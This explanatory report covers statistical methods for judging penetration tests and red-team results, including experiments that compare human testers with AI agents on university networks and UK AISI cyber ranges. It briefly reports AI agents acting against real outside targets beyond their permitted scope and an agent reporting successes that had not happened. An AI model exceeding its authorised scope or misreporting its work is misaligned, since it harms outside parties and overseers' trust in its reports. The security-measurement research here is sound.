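By 2026, many researchers using AI tools to search the same software were finding the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of Linux, complained in May that duplicate reports had made the project's private security mailing list almost unmanageable. A maintainer cited in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...* said the list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most of the reports were sound. SoylentNews quotes Torvalds telling researchers who had found a bug with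 AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too."

This suggests that the 2017 rates are too low for flaws that common AI tools can find. These accounts don't give a new rate, because nobody in them counted duplicates as a share of all flaws, and maintainers notice duplicates more than flaws that only one person has found.

If attackers use the same tools as testers, fixing what those tools find will close more of the paths that attackers would have taken. But two red teams that use the same AI model are not independent. Their findings will overlap more because they share a model, so capture-recapture will underestimate how many ways in both teams missed. Anyone using the method should give the teams different tools, and preferably different models.

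The Linux case also shows how a new method can restart a discovery curve. People had been searching the kernel, the core of the system, for decades when the AI tools arrived. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release...* that the kernel was approaching 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per release. In November, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relayed Torvalds's suggestion that the worst might be over. Even if he is right, the decline would show only that the present tools are running out of flaws they can find, and a better model could start another surge.

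### How much a repair lowers success probability

The effect of closing a path depends on how likely attackers were to find it and how many alternatives they have. Let an attacker find and exploit path i with probability qᵢ, independently of the other paths. The campaign fails only if every path fails, so its success probability is:

p = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

Closing a path removes its factor from the product. The figures here are invented:

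| Paths open to the attacker | Paths closed after the test | Success probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 easy (50% each) and 30 hard (1% each) | The 3 easy ones | 91% | 26% |
| 40 alike (5% each) | Any 10 | 87% | 79% |
| Same 33 paths as in the first row, but a stronger attacker (90% for easy, 10% for hard) | The 3 easy ones | Nearly 100% | 96% |

In the first row, three repairs remove most of the danger because nearly every successful attacker would have used one of the repaired paths. Spring quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier making a similar point, that flaws are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones greatly improves security. In the second row, ten repairs achieve little because attackers still have 30 other paths. The third row has the same organization and repairs as the first, but the repairs hardly hinder an attacker who is good at finding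 hard paths. A successful round of repairs can therefore be good evidence of protection against ordinary criminals but almost no evidence of protection against a state.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) cites earlier work arguing that the returns from testing a large system soon diminish once the obvious bugs are gone. The RAND figures are compatible with this. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate may mean flaws are very numerous, so closing one gives only modest protection. But it may also mean flaws are very hard to find, in which case an attacker who loses one may have trouble replacing it.

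New weaknesses can also cancel the benefit. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that if developers change the code quickly, they may add vulnerabilities faster than anyone repairs them.

Repairs do the most good when they remove something that many paths share. Suppose all 40 paths in the second row rely on the same administrator password, which is stored on every laptop. Removing the password from the laptops closes all 40, including the 30 the testers never found. If the owner only retrains the employee who opened the phishing email, the other 39 stay open. A list of closed findings doesn't show which kind of repair the owner made, so an outsider should ask about the cause of each finding.

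After the repairs, owners often ask the same testers to confirm that the old paths no longer work. This checks the repairs but provides no evidence about other paths. A new team that chooses its own route is a better test of whether success probability has fallen. If it gets in quickly by a path the first team missed, the organization is probably closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

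## Controlled experiments with human and AI attackers

If a second red team gets in after a round of repairs, it may have found a path that the first team missed, or it may be a better team. An owner who pays for one test at a time can't tell which. Researchers can better distinguish between these explanations by setting several attackers on the same target and comparing the results.

### Ten professionals on one network

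For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack the live computer science networks of a large research university, which connect about 8,000 machines. Each tester received a student-level account and a prepared attack machine and worked for up to ten hours over four days.

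The ten testers made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, with a median of 6.5. Their 69 valid findings covered 49 different flaws. The two best testers each found about a quarter of these flaws, and the two weakest each found 6%. These shares overstate the testers' power to find flaws, because they exclude the unknown number that all ten missed.

Two of the flaws were easy to find. Eight testers found a device that let anyone operate a Windows machine remotely without a password, and six found a flaw in a server's management console. The other 47 flaws accounted for 55 findings, so at least 39 of them were found by only one tester. Fuzzing researchers estimate the chance of a new discovery by dividing the number of things seen once by the total number of observations. Here, that gives a 39/69, or 57%, chance that the next valid finding would have been new to the whole group.

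The easy flaws also make capture-recapture estimates too low. Two testers picked at random from the ten would share about one flaw on average, usually an easy one. With these averages, the formula gives a total of about 41 flaws, fewer than the ten testers found between them.

Yet all ten testers found at least one flaw that gave system or administrator access to a machine. If the objective had been to get such access anywhere on the network, all ten would have succeeded, and it would hardly have mattered whom the university hired. The choice of tester could matter a great deal for a harder objective. If the only way to reach a certain file had been through a flaw that only one tester found, a university that hired one of the ten at random would have had a 90% chance of hearing that the tester could not reach the file.

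Testers also disagreed with the researchers about how serious their findings were, and an owner who reads only one report sees only that tester's judgement. One tester described a directory that exposed 27,000 users as informational, but the researchers graded it critical. Another called an exposed database client critical, and the researchers graded it low.

Lin and colleagues measured how long testers were active by their typing and found no correlation with success. Some testers started a scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as the scans ran. Weaker testers relied too much on automated tools and did not check the output.

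The experiment measured how many weaknesses people found with little interference from defenders. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The test lasted ten hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and a longer test might have narrowed the differences between testers. One of the two testers with 13 findings had scouted the public part of the network before receiving the attack machine.

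Researchers can count missed flaws more cleanly in source code, because they can plant the flaws themselves. In an early experiment of this kind, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) asked developers to find vulnerable code in a web application called Anchor CMS. Developers who review code recognize some familiar kinds of flaw, such as those that let an attacker run a script in another person's browser, but they find few flaws overall. Many who miss a common flaw can find it once someone warns them it is there.

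### Testers who know about decoys

Equally skilled testers can get different results because they know different things. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues examined this in the Tularosa study using decoys, fake machines that no employee has any reason to touch, so any contact with one is a sign of an intruder. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) reports that the study had 130 participants, all red team members.

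*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants attacked identical copies of one simulated network for two days. One group faced decoys without a warning, a second received a warning but faced no decoys, a third had both, and a control group had neither.

The participants who faced decoys without a warning set off the most decoy alarms. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes the test result from Ferguson-Walter's thesis as F(6, 246) = 9.08, p < 0.001, with a partial eta squared of 0.181. This means that the condition accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in alarms, and differences among people in the same condition accounted for the rest. The decoys and warnings had a clear effect, but it was smaller than those individual differences.

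Participants who knew about the deception took much longer to act. Both the decoys and the mere suggestion of them affected how far participants got towards the real machines, and those who believed deception was in use more often expressed confusion and self-doubt. An owner who tells testers about its decoys can therefore expect fewer alarms and a slower attack. It is hard to say whether informed or uninformed testers better represent a real intruder without knowing what the intruder expects to find.

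The Tularosa study measured alarms and progress over two days, which differ considerably from the chance of reaching an objective in a 12-week exercise. Other experiments with decoys measured detection directly. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) cites one by Han and colleagues in which decoys on a website detected 67% of 150 participants and raised few false alarms. With that many participants, the exact confidence interval is only about 59% to 74%. Few red team programmes could match this precision, but the figure applies to one set of decoys and one group of attackers.

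### The same staff and different lures

The difficulty of the attack can matter more than who carries it out. Phishing tests give the clearest numbers, because an organization can send the same email to thousands of people. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, with 19,789 employees and ten different emails. The hospital randomly assigned employees to a control group or one of four kinds of training, and randomized which emails they received and in what order. An employee failed by clicking the link.

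A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of its recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. A message about open enrolment fooled only 7.6%, although it also concerned staff benefits. The gap between the most and least effective lures was about 17 times the average effect of training, which was 1.7 percentage points.

Suppose a red team sends one of these emails to ten employees and needs only one click. If the employees decide independently, the lure alone can turn a probable failure into a near-certain success:

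| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked | Chance of at least one click among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% | 17% |
| Open enrolment | 7.6% | 55% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 87% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 97% |

Nearly 18,000 people received the vacation email, so sampling error is very small, with a 95% interval of about 30.1% to 31.5%. But that estimate applies to only one email. An organization that used the vacation lure one year and the password lure the next could report a 94% fall in clicks without any change in its staff. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that every assessment of training needs an untrained control group that receives the same lures.

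The share of employees who had clicked at least once also rose with repeated emails, from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. Someone who ignores one email may well fall for a later one, so the result of a single email is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who sends many.

The click rates help estimate how likely the first stage of an attack is to succeed, but that calculation also needs a separate estimate for the email filters. The hospital configured its filters to let the simulated messages through, whereas a criminal's message would have to get past them. A click also does not necessarily lead to a breach, because it may not give the attacker a working password.

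### AI agents on the university network

Lin and colleagues also had AI agents test the university's network. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and tracks its work. The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, uses one model to supervise several others. Its stronger configuration made nine valid findings in ten hours. It ranked second, behind the best of the ten professionals, on a score that rises with the severity and technical difficulty of the findings.

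An AI tester might seem easier to standardize than a human one, since anyone can run the same model again. But the researchers ran the model GPT-5 in five scaffolds on the same network, with very different results:

| Scaffold around GPT-5 | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | 0 (stalled early) | – |
| MAPTA | 0 (refused the task) | – |

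The human scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. The last row shows an extreme case of the poor tester, since a model that refuses to attack will fail against any network. The model's name alone is therefore not enough to identify an AI tester.

People and agents missed different flaws. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical screens and missed the remote-control flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Both configurations of ARTEMIS broke into an older server that none of the professionals did. The server's encryption was so outdated that the professionals' browsers refused to load the page, and the professionals gave up. The agents used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. A human team and an AI team together would probably find more flaws than two human teams or two AI teams.

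The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed. It found each flaw at least once, though not every flaw at every level of hint. They conclude that the agent had trouble recognizing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. A test that finds no flaws is therefore limited evidence of protection, because an attacker with no more technical skill than the tester might still succeed with a better idea of where to look.

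ARTEMIS also reported more false successes than the humans. It once reported that a default password worked when the server had actually sent it back to the login page. When an agent reports its own successes, someone has to check them, which adds to the agent's cost. The cheaper configuration cost about $18 an hour before checking, compared with $60 for a professional.

### Repeated attacks on a simulated network

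The university repaired the flaws before the researchers published, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the same network. A cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks, avoids this problem because its operators can return it to its starting state after every run.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how hard it is to break in. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

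In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site.

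| Attacker | Range | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals overlap so much that the first two rows alone do not establish an improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier checkpoint never completed that range. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

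Two checkpoints with the same name caused confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier, weaker version. A test report should therefore name the exact checkpoint as well as the scaffold.

A test report should also give the attacker's budget. AISI allowed each run 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. Some of the seven failed runs in April may therefore be censored results, meaning runs that would have succeeded with a larger budget. An attacker who can pay for more tokens could succeed more often with the same model.

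### A hardened range

The Last Ones was arguably an easy target. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI planted no route to the objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research part of the network.

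On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the objective in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of a single fast run.

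"Every completed run" is hard to interpret without a count, because three successes out of three would be much weaker evidence than ten out of ten. It also matters why any runs were left out as incomplete. Leaving out runs that a technical fault interrupted would do little harm, but leaving out runs that exhausted their budget would make the models look more reliable than they are.

An owner who had tested this network with only GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail, and could have repeated the test many more times without learning that a stronger model would get in. The upper confidence bound from those tests would have been correct for GPT-5.6 Sol but badly misleading for GPT-6 Astra.

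Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on challenges that use real software and hardware, also without planted flaws. Success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on challenges graded easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so these grades barely reflect what was difficult for that model. Anyone using a difficulty rating to predict an AI attacker's success should first check that AI attackers succeed less often on challenges rated harder.

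Zero Energy had its own weaknesses as a test. The operators switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. And the range had no security team to respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

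### What repetition adds and what a range leaves out

Ranges make large samples affordable. At $168 a run, the 29 repelled attacks needed for a 10% bound would cost about $4,900, and the 299 needed for a 1% bound about $50,000. Failed runs could cost more, because they continue until the budget runs out. With enough copies of the range, many attacks can run at once, so the owner doesn't have to wait years for results.

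AISI could also narrow its intervals fairly cheaply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with the older Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. A hundred runs would cost $8,500, and 30 successes would give an interval of 21% to 40%, instead of the 7% to 65% from ten runs.

Resetting also removes some of the dependence between campaigns. Human testers remember what worked last time, and defenders who have seen one attack are more alert to the next. Neither effect occurs when an AI agent starts each run without notes from earlier runs, against a restored network. The agent's runs can still differ because the output of language models is usually partly random. The share of successful runs estimates that agent's probability of success on that range.

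Every run on the same range meets the same flaws in how it was built. A thousand attacks on Zero Energy would all face the same misconfigured router. If the question is how well hardened networks in general resist an agent, runs on one range are observations from a single group, and the design effect applies. Suppose the correlation between runs on the same range is 0.5, an invented figure. A hundred runs on one range are then equivalent to about two independent observations, while ten runs on each of ten ranges are equivalent to about 18. Zero Energy took five months to build, so the evidence is now limited by the number of networks rather than the number of attacks.

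A range also lacks the people who make a real organization vulnerable. The Last Ones has no employees to phish, and Zero Energy had no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a company. Those extra machines and services may help an attacker by providing more ways in, or hinder one who has to work out which of 8,000 machines matter.

The absence of human defenders could matter most. An agent might be able to carry out all 32 steps of The Last Ones without a mistake, but have a 5% chance at each step of alerting defenders who then stop the attack. If those chances are independent, it would complete only 19% of its attacks. With a 1% chance per step, it would complete 72%. That gap is larger than the one between 3 and 6 successes in ten, and testing on a range without defenders can't show which figure is closer to the truth. AISI has said it will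 add active monitoring and real-time incident response to later ranges.

Live networks would supply the staff and clutter missing from these experiments, but AI testers have already left their permitted scope. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents acted against real outside targets in 10 of 122 AISI runs in July 2026.

Results from AI testers also go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the models it tested that spring exceeded this trend. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and AISI found in July that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on its security tests. An organization that repels today's strongest closed model therefore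 has some evidence of how it would fare against the tools ordinary criminals may have in half a year. If it tests with last year's model, it learns mainly about attackers who still use older models.

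## Time to objective and tester effort as graded results

Testers can succeed equally often at two organizations even when one is much harder to break into. Suppose each organization commissions five 12-week tests, and testers reach the objective in four of the five at each. They succeed in weeks 2, 4, 5 and 9 at organization A, and in weeks 8, 10, 11 and 12 at organization B. An attacker who gives up after six weeks would have succeeded in three of A's five tests and in none of B's.

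The difference affects an attacker's chance of success because most attackers give up at some point. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which is about people trying to misuse an AI model, simulates this by combining the chance of success after a given time with the share of attackers who keep trying for that long. Suppose 70% of attackers give up after three weeks, 25% after six and 5% after 12 (invented figures). An attacker's average chance of success is then 33% at A (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.8) and 4% at B.

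### What the clock should measure

Timing attackers is an idea from reliability engineering, which usually measures how long a machine runs before it fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* proposed treating a security breach as the counterpart of a failure. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) tested this at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where 13 students attacked a network of 22 workstations. They pointed out that time without attacks is no evidence of resistance, so the measure has to be effort rather than elapsed time. They counted the attacker's skill, time, money and other resources as effort, but found no clear way to combine these into one number.

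In one of the students' attacks, a password-guessing program ran on 22 workstations at once for about 24 hours and found seven passwords. The attack took about one day of calendar time and 528 hours of machine time, but probably only a few hours of the student's own work. A test report should therefore give calendar time, staff hours and money separately. Calendar time matters because defenders have to react in it. Staff hours allow a team of two to be compared with a team of six, and money covers the tools and computing power that replace staff.

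The parties also have to agree on when the clock starts and stops. A reasonable choice is to start at the testers' first contact with the target, time the preparation separately, and stop when the testers can prove they have reached the objective. If the test ends before that, the result is censored.

Testers can underreport or overreport their own hours. Some of the Chalmers students reported only their time at the keyboard and left out planning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports attempts to get around a language model's safeguards, instead estimated hours from access logs. It divided time into short intervals, counted a tester as active in any interval with at least one query, and calibrated the total against a survey in which testers may have overstated their hours. Estimates from logs can also count an automated script's activity as a person's work.

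### From five tests to a survival curve

The standard way to handle censored times is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies to the time that software flaws remain unfixed. For red team tests, the survival curve S(t) is the estimated chance that the organization is still holding out after t weeks:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every week up to t in which a test succeeded

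Here n is the number of tests still running without success at the start of that week, and d is the number that succeed during it. For organization A:

| Week | Tests still running | Successes | Estimated chance of still holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

The median time to objective, the week when the curve first falls to 50% or below, is week 5 at A and week 11 at B.

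The estimator can also handle tests of different lengths. If A had halted its unsuccessful test after week 3, that test would count among those running in week 2 but not in week 4, and the curve would fall to 53% in week 4 instead of 60%. The estimate is reliable only if the halt had nothing to do with the testers' progress. If an owner stops a test because the testers are close to reaching the payments server, the test most likely to succeed is removed, and the curve makes the organization look safer than it is.

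A simpler summary assumes that testers succeed at a constant rate. The five tests at A took 2 + 4 + 5 + 9 + 12 = 32 team-weeks, where a team-week is one team's work for one week. Four successes in 32 team-weeks is one success per 8 team-weeks. The average would be too short if the unsuccessful test were left out (5 weeks) or counted as a success in week 12 (6.4 weeks).

With a constant rate λ, the chance of no success after t weeks is exp(−λt). A rate of one success per 8 weeks implies a median time to success of 5.5 weeks, close to the 5 weeks on the curve. At B the estimate is about one success per 13 weeks, but the constant-rate assumption fits less well, because at that rate the chance of all five tests going past week 6 without a success would be only about 10%.

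*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents, summarizes results without assuming a constant rate. It plots successes against the number of attack strategies tried, rather than weeks, and measures the area under the curve. This measure can distinguish two systems that end with similar success rates but took different amounts of effort to break. If we use weeks for A and B, the area is the average time for which testers had already reached the objective, which was 5.6 of the 12 weeks for A and 1.4 for B.

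Recording the time to objective provides more information from each test, but five tests are still a small sample. The 95% interval for A's rate runs from roughly one success every 3 weeks to one every 29 weeks. Even the difference between A and B could be due to chance, since two equally protected organizations would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

### What repelled effort rules out

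If testers never succeed, the constant-rate model still gives an upper bound. The chance of no success in T team-weeks is exp(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives:

upper bound on λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T

After 60 team-weeks without a success, the bound is about 0.05 successes per team-week, or one in 20 weeks. An attacker who spends E team-weeks then succeeds with a probability of at most 1 − 0.05^(E/60):

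| Attacker's effort (team-weeks) | Upper bound after 60 repelled team-weeks | Repelled team-weeks needed for a 10% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28 |
| 4 | 18% | 114 |
| 12 | 45% | 341 |
| 26 | 73% | 739 |
| 52 | 93% | 1,478 |

The 45% in the third row is the bound given earlier for five repelled campaigns, each lasting 12 weeks in this case. The same record is fairly good evidence of protection against an intruder who tries for a week, but almost no evidence of protection against one who works for a year.

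The bound also gives a value to results that would otherwise be reported without one. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes an authorized attempt to de-anonymize a set of search records. In one direction of attack, the testers scored 93 hits in 153 hours, or one per 1.6 hours. In the other they scored none in 32 hours, and the paper lists the hours per hit as "not defined". With 95% confidence, the rate in that direction was below one hit per 10.6 hours, less than a sixth of the rate in the first.

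The 73% for 26 team-weeks assumes that the rate stays constant beyond the length of the tests. If the 60 team-weeks came from five tests of 12 weeks, there is no data past week 12. An attacker who needs five months to get an accomplice hired as an administrator would fail in every such test but might succeed every time in real life.

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with mathematical problems that nobody has yet solved efficiently. *GAUGE* (2026) fits a survival curve to 22 generations of cryptographic assumptions, 10 of which had been broken, after 6 to 22 years. For families with no breaks, such as factoring, the curve stays at 100% and gives no median survival time, which the paper calls "a statement about the state of evidence".

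### How the times are distributed

Evidence for a constant rate of breaches comes from intrusion experiments with students. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from these experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. Success is rare in the learning phase, and a companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes the successes that do occur to luck. Success is considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, then becomes rare again in the innovative phase, when attackers have to find new methods. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as expected if breaches occur at a constant rate.

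If testers have used up the standard methods without success, an attacker like them will probably make slower progress from then on, and the 73% is too pessimistic. If they spent most of a short test learning their way around the network, it may be too optimistic. Their logs should show which happened.

The Chalmers pilot fits the idea of a productive standard phase. The students submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports over seven weeks, almost half of them in the first days. About two thirds of their methods were standard. Nine students tried to restart a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to take over the whole system. But the students had accounts and physical access to the workstations, and the system had only modest protection, so their speed is weak evidence about a 12-week attack on a bank.

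*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) tested the exponential assumption on a much larger scale, using the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted poorly. A lognormal distribution was better for the times between intrusions, and a Pareto distribution was better for the time to the first one. Both have longer tails than the exponential, so some computers go without an intrusion for far longer than a constant rate would predict. Computers that had already suffered intrusions also tended to suffer the next one sooner.

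A long tail matters most for patient attackers. Suppose an exponential and a lognormal distribution both have a median of 5.5 weeks, and the lognormal has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale. The chance that an attacker still hasn't succeeded after a year of effort is less than 0.2% under the exponential and about 7% under the lognormal. Holm's data don't settle which distribution suits a red team, because they record calendar time between detections, which depends on both how often attackers came and how long each one needed.

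Other records of real incidents are no more helpful. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined a public incident database with a field for time to compromise. Every value entered there matched the incident date, so the field added no information about the timing of the attack.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, built a model to fill such gaps. Working at Idaho National Laboratory, they estimated how long an attacker needs to take over one component of an industrial control system:

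| Attacker's situation | Assumed time | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Has a working exploit for a known flaw | 1 day on average | Beta |
| Knows of a flaw but has no exploit ready | 5.8 days for each flaw tried | Gamma |
| Has no usable flaw and must find or wait for one | About 21 days for an expert, more for others | Exponential |

The expected time is the average of the times for each situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. The model assumes that experts have exploits ready for 450 of the 9,447 known flaws, so an expert facing a component with 19 known flaws has a 60% chance that one of those exploits fits. The attack is expected to take 1 day if one fits and 5.8 days if none does, so the expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. For a novice, the estimate is 55.5 days.

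The laboratory's case study compared the control system before and after security work that cut its serious flaws by 86%. The most exposed component still had 11 of its 19 flaws, and the expected time to take it over rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days for an expert and from 55.5 to 79.1 days for a novice. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes compromise graphs, which are network diagrams that give each step an estimated time. The quickest route determines how well protected the target is, and fixing flaws elsewhere doesn't slow an attacker who takes that route.

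McQueen and colleagues estimated these numbers and say they haven't validated them. They assumed the number of exploits available at each skill level, and chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because earlier experiments by Jonsson had found that two non-professionals needed about four hours. The model therefore doesn't independently support the student data.

### Objections to timing testers

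Testers usually stop once they have reached the objective. Some of the Chalmers students lost interest as soon as they controlled the server, disappointed that it had been so easy. The time to a first success therefore measures only the quickest path that a team found. That is enough to judge the danger on the day of the test, since an attacker needs only one path, but it is not enough to judge the danger after a repair. Suppose all four successes at A used the same path and the owner closes it. The teams then have no successes by any other path in 32 team-weeks, which is consistent with a rate of up to one success per 11 weeks. Even this figure counts the time testers spent on the first path as time spent looking for others. It would be better to close the path, keep the team at work and time the next success.

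Untimed preparation causes a larger distortion. Verizon's breach study found that attackers most often needed seconds or minutes to compromise a first machine. A critic quoted by TechTarget objected that this leaves out the reconnaissance that produced the password or revealed the weak server. The testers of the search records spent 98 hours on strategy and planning, and including those hours raises the time per hit from 2.0 hours to 3.0. Attackers who hold ready-made exploits, like those in the private collection that RAND studied, have done much of their work before choosing a victim. Timing preparation separately lets a reader decide how much of it to count. For example, if a criminal group uses one tool against fifty companies, only a fiftieth of the effort that went into the tool belongs to each attack.

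Leg-ups also distort the time to objective, because a team that receives a login in week 4 has skipped work of unknown length. The remedy is to time the attack separately before and after the leg-up, and to treat the first time as censored at the leg-up. But control teams give leg-ups to testers who are stuck, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that those testers would have done as well as the others. As a result, the curve makes the outer defences look weaker than they are. Giving a leg-up on a fixed date, such as the end of week 4, to every team that has not got in avoids this bias.

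Differences in skill between teams can make the success rate appear to fall over time even when each team's rate is constant. Suppose half of all teams succeed once in 4 weeks on average and the other half once in 40. The average rate at the start is one success per 7 weeks. By week 12 most of the faster teams have finished, so the average rate among the remaining teams is about one success per 26 weeks, although none of them has slowed down. An owner who saw only the pooled times might conclude that the inner defences were stronger than the outer ones. Such mixing could also produce long tails like those in Holm's data. This is a reason to publish each team's times with a description of its experience.

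Real attackers can also work in parallel. If ten teams attack A, each averaging one success per 8 weeks, the chance that at least one succeeds within a week is 71%, the same as for one team working ten weeks. Measuring effort in team-weeks accounts for this as long as the teams try different things.

AI tools shorten all these times. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that the same attack on a laboratory network took 182 minutes with one model and 134 with its successor. Testers therefore need to report the date of the test and the tools used alongside any measured time.

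### The race between attacker and responder

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives two reasons to measure how long an attack takes: a slow attack gives defenders time to act, and attackers are less likely to pursue a target that takes more resources to attack. But time to objective is hard to interpret without a time to detection from the same test. For example, an organization that testers need nine weeks to get through is well protected if its blue team reacts within two weeks, but poorly protected if nobody would have noticed the attack in a year.

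Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* describes how the company's red team measures these times. Time to detection runs from a tester action that should set off an alert until responders receive an alert they can act on. Time to containment runs from that alert until the testers can do nothing more. Time to eviction ends when the defenders have removed every foothold, but Adobe gives its start both as the first alert and as the moment when the testers install their first lasting foothold. These two starting points might be months apart if an intruder goes unnoticed.

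Adobe also rates the difficulty of each stage of an attack from 1 to 5 so that it can compare results across years. The rating depends partly on how much time the testers needed. If better defences slow the testers down, the rating rises too, and a comparison that adjusts for difficulty will hide part of the improvement.

Suppose the defenders at organization A would have contained the five attacks in these weeks:

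| Test | Objective reached | Contained | Outcome for a real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 2 | Week 6 | Succeeds |
| 2 | Week 4, after a restart | Week 1 | Stopped |
| 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Succeeds |
| 4 | Week 9, after a restart | Week 3 | Stopped |
| 5 | Not reached | Week 4 | Stopped |

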